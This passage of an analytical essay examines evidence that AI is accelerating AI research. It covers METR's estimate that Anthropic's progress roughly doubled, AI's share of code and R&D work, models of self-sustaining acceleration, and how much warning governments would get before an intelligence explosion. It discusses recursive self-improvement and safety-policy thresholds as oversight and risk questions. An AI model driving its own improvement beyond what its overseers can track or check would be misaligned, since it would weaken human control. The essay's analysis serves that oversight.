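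Hanson did better on two other points. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to differ so much that an improvement to one would do little for another, whereas Hanson expected designs to converge. Nearly all leading systems now use the Transformer, and a better version of it helps with language, speech and images. Yudkowsky also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Progress since 2012 has taken enormous amounts of computing power. The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall and concluded that forecasters should prefer concepts that have already predicted something correctly.

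Several readers disagreed. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the paper that introduced the Transformer than from a shipment of modern chips. Another pointed out that developers mostly train new models from scratch instead of reusing what the old ones learned, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. A third said that predictions people still argue about afterwards are like astrology.

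The conclusion about computing power looks less secure than it did in 2023. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so finding those algorithms still took far more computing power than a desktop has.

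None of these questions were about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's forecast of "weeks or hours" applies only once an AI can improve itself without people, and it remains untested.

### A doubled pace at one company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks show how capable AI systems are but not how much they speed up AI development. METR therefore looked for evidence inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

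The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

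The result also depends on where the analyst places the break between the old trend and the new one. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it compared growth before and after two possible breaks. Growth became 1.86 times as fast if the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it was placed at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview. An analyst who chooses the break after seeing the scores can easily make an ordinary jump look like a new trend.

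METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its 80% figure for AI's share is much less certain. Other causes probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025, and METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The largest revision in the table above rests mainly on evidence that the public can't see, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's judgement is still more credible than a company's own announcement, because METR took no payment and could disclose that redactions existed.

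Outsiders who estimate software progress usually attribute to software whatever improvement computing power doesn't explain. According to Kaplan's post, public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high, and most of the models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the percentage overestimate grew over the years, outsiders have attributed to computing power some gains that came from software, and both the rate of software progress and r are higher than they thought. If the percentage stayed the same, the growth rates are unaffected.

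### Large shares and small speed-ups

Companies more readily publish figures on how much work AI does than on how fast they progress. In October 2026, Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast.

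AI's share of code can rise without anyone working faster. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, the AI's share is 90%, but the engineer has saved no time. Even useful code has to wait for human review, which The Decoder reports has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The 26% figure for research and development is more informative because it covers more than code. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement,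 to AL5, where AI works alone.

In August, none of the measured work had reached AL5. Claude led about 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. These ratings came from a model in the same family as the models that did the work, and they show who led each task, not how long it took. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the original work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

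Extrapolating the share is risky too. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 99% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it around June 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 AI workdays for every human workday measures effort, not results. Google DeepMind published findings closer to a measure of results, and Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

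Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in November. The two statements may be compatible. Ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow without more research effort, and AI could be supplying the extra effort that keeps it steady.

### What a doubling requires

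Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress in capabilities comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows as before, software has to supply the whole acceleration:

software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's share of earlier progress

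A doubled overall pace implies that software progress sped up 3 times if software's share was a half, and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

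By the same calculation, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, so a large productivity gain can go with modest acceleration.

It also provides some evidence about σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal shares of the budget, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so a 2.5-fold speed-up in software would be impossible. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, then either σ is above 0.5 or AI has also made experiments more efficient.

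### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A faster pace does not maintain itself automatically. In the standard model, if software progresses twice as fast, ideas also get harder to find twice as fast, and research labour has to grow at twice its old rate to compensate. Hiring supplies only the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest:

yearly growth in AI's uplift = (yearly growth of the workforce)^(*m* − 1)

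Here uplift is how many times faster AI makes the researchers, and *m* is how many times faster software now progresses. Progress keeps accelerating if uplift grows faster than this, and slows if it doesn't keep up.

If the workforce grows 2.3-fold a year, as it does at the leading companies, uplift has to grow 2.3-fold a year to sustain a doubled pace and about fivefold a year to sustain a tripled one. These figures treat labour as the only input. If computing power for experiments matters equally and grows no faster than before, AI has to make up for that too. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the growth in OpenAI's staff and computing, uplift would then have to grow about ninefold a year for a doubled pace and 74-fold for a tripled one.

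In surveys, Anthropic staff estimated the uplift at about 4 in April 2026 and 12 in the autumn, a growth rate of roughly seven- to ninefold a year. That is enough if only labour matters, but probably not if computing power matters equally. The surveys are also poor evidence, because the April figure concerned coding and METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier use of a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

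### Better measurements and experiments

Companies could help distinguish between these possibilities by reporting what fraction of research spending goes on computing instead of salaries, and how researchers divide their time between having ideas, supervising AI and checking its work. If checking takes up a growing share of their time, the remaining human work is becoming the bottleneck, however much of the code AI writes. The computing share of spending is harder to interpret, because it also rises when chips become more expensive.

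Another indicator is how well AI chooses what to try next, which matters more as execution becomes easier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched or beat the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test used difficult points, it does not show how well Claude would make routine decisions.

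Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish AI's share of research, how they oversee AI agents and how they allocate computing power, and that outside evaluators monitor the figures. Data on the allocation of computing power is hard to get. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

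Even complete records can't separate the effects of labour and computing power, which have grown together, so Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. One option is Trammell's test, which compares groups with different numbers of agents, if every group gets the same computing power. λ would be about 0.7 if groups with twice as many agents made 1.6 times as much progress, and 0.5 if they made 1.4 times as much. With r at 1.39, progress would become ten times as fast after 32 months in the first case and 44 months in the second. Varying the computing power while keeping the number of agents fixed would provide a way to estimate σ similarly.

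Such an experiment takes weeks and needs no outside estimate of past progress. Researchers would have to run it at several scales, because results from small models may not hold for large ones. It would measure returns only for the designs and agents available at the time. Repeating it with each new generation would show whether the returns were falling.

### How much warning there would be

Anthropic already has an alarm of this kind. Its safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from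 one of the indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has now crossed it. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 could not have settled whether the true value was above or below 2. A government that waits until it is certain of a doubling will act late. It could instead act once the whole interval lies above a lower value, such as 1.3.

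In the standard model, a late alarm would leave much less time to respond. If doubling times shrink by a constant percentage, the time until progress is *M* times as fast is proportional to 1 − 1/*M*, which is 0.5 for a doubling of the pace and 0.9 for a tenfold speed-up. So when the pace has doubled, more than half of the time to the tenfold speed-up has passed, however fast the explosion is. In the 17-month calculation, less than eight months remain at that point.

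A government that waits for a doubling before it starts setting up its inspectorate, which takes two years, will therefore be ready in time only if the whole acceleration takes at least four and a half years. Finding out about the doubling also takes time. Anthropic's growth changed around October 2025, Mythos Preview made the change visible six months later, in April 2026, and METR's assessment appeared in November, thirteen months after the change. With a six-month delay, the acceleration has to take more than five and a half years, and with a thirteen-month delay, almost seven.
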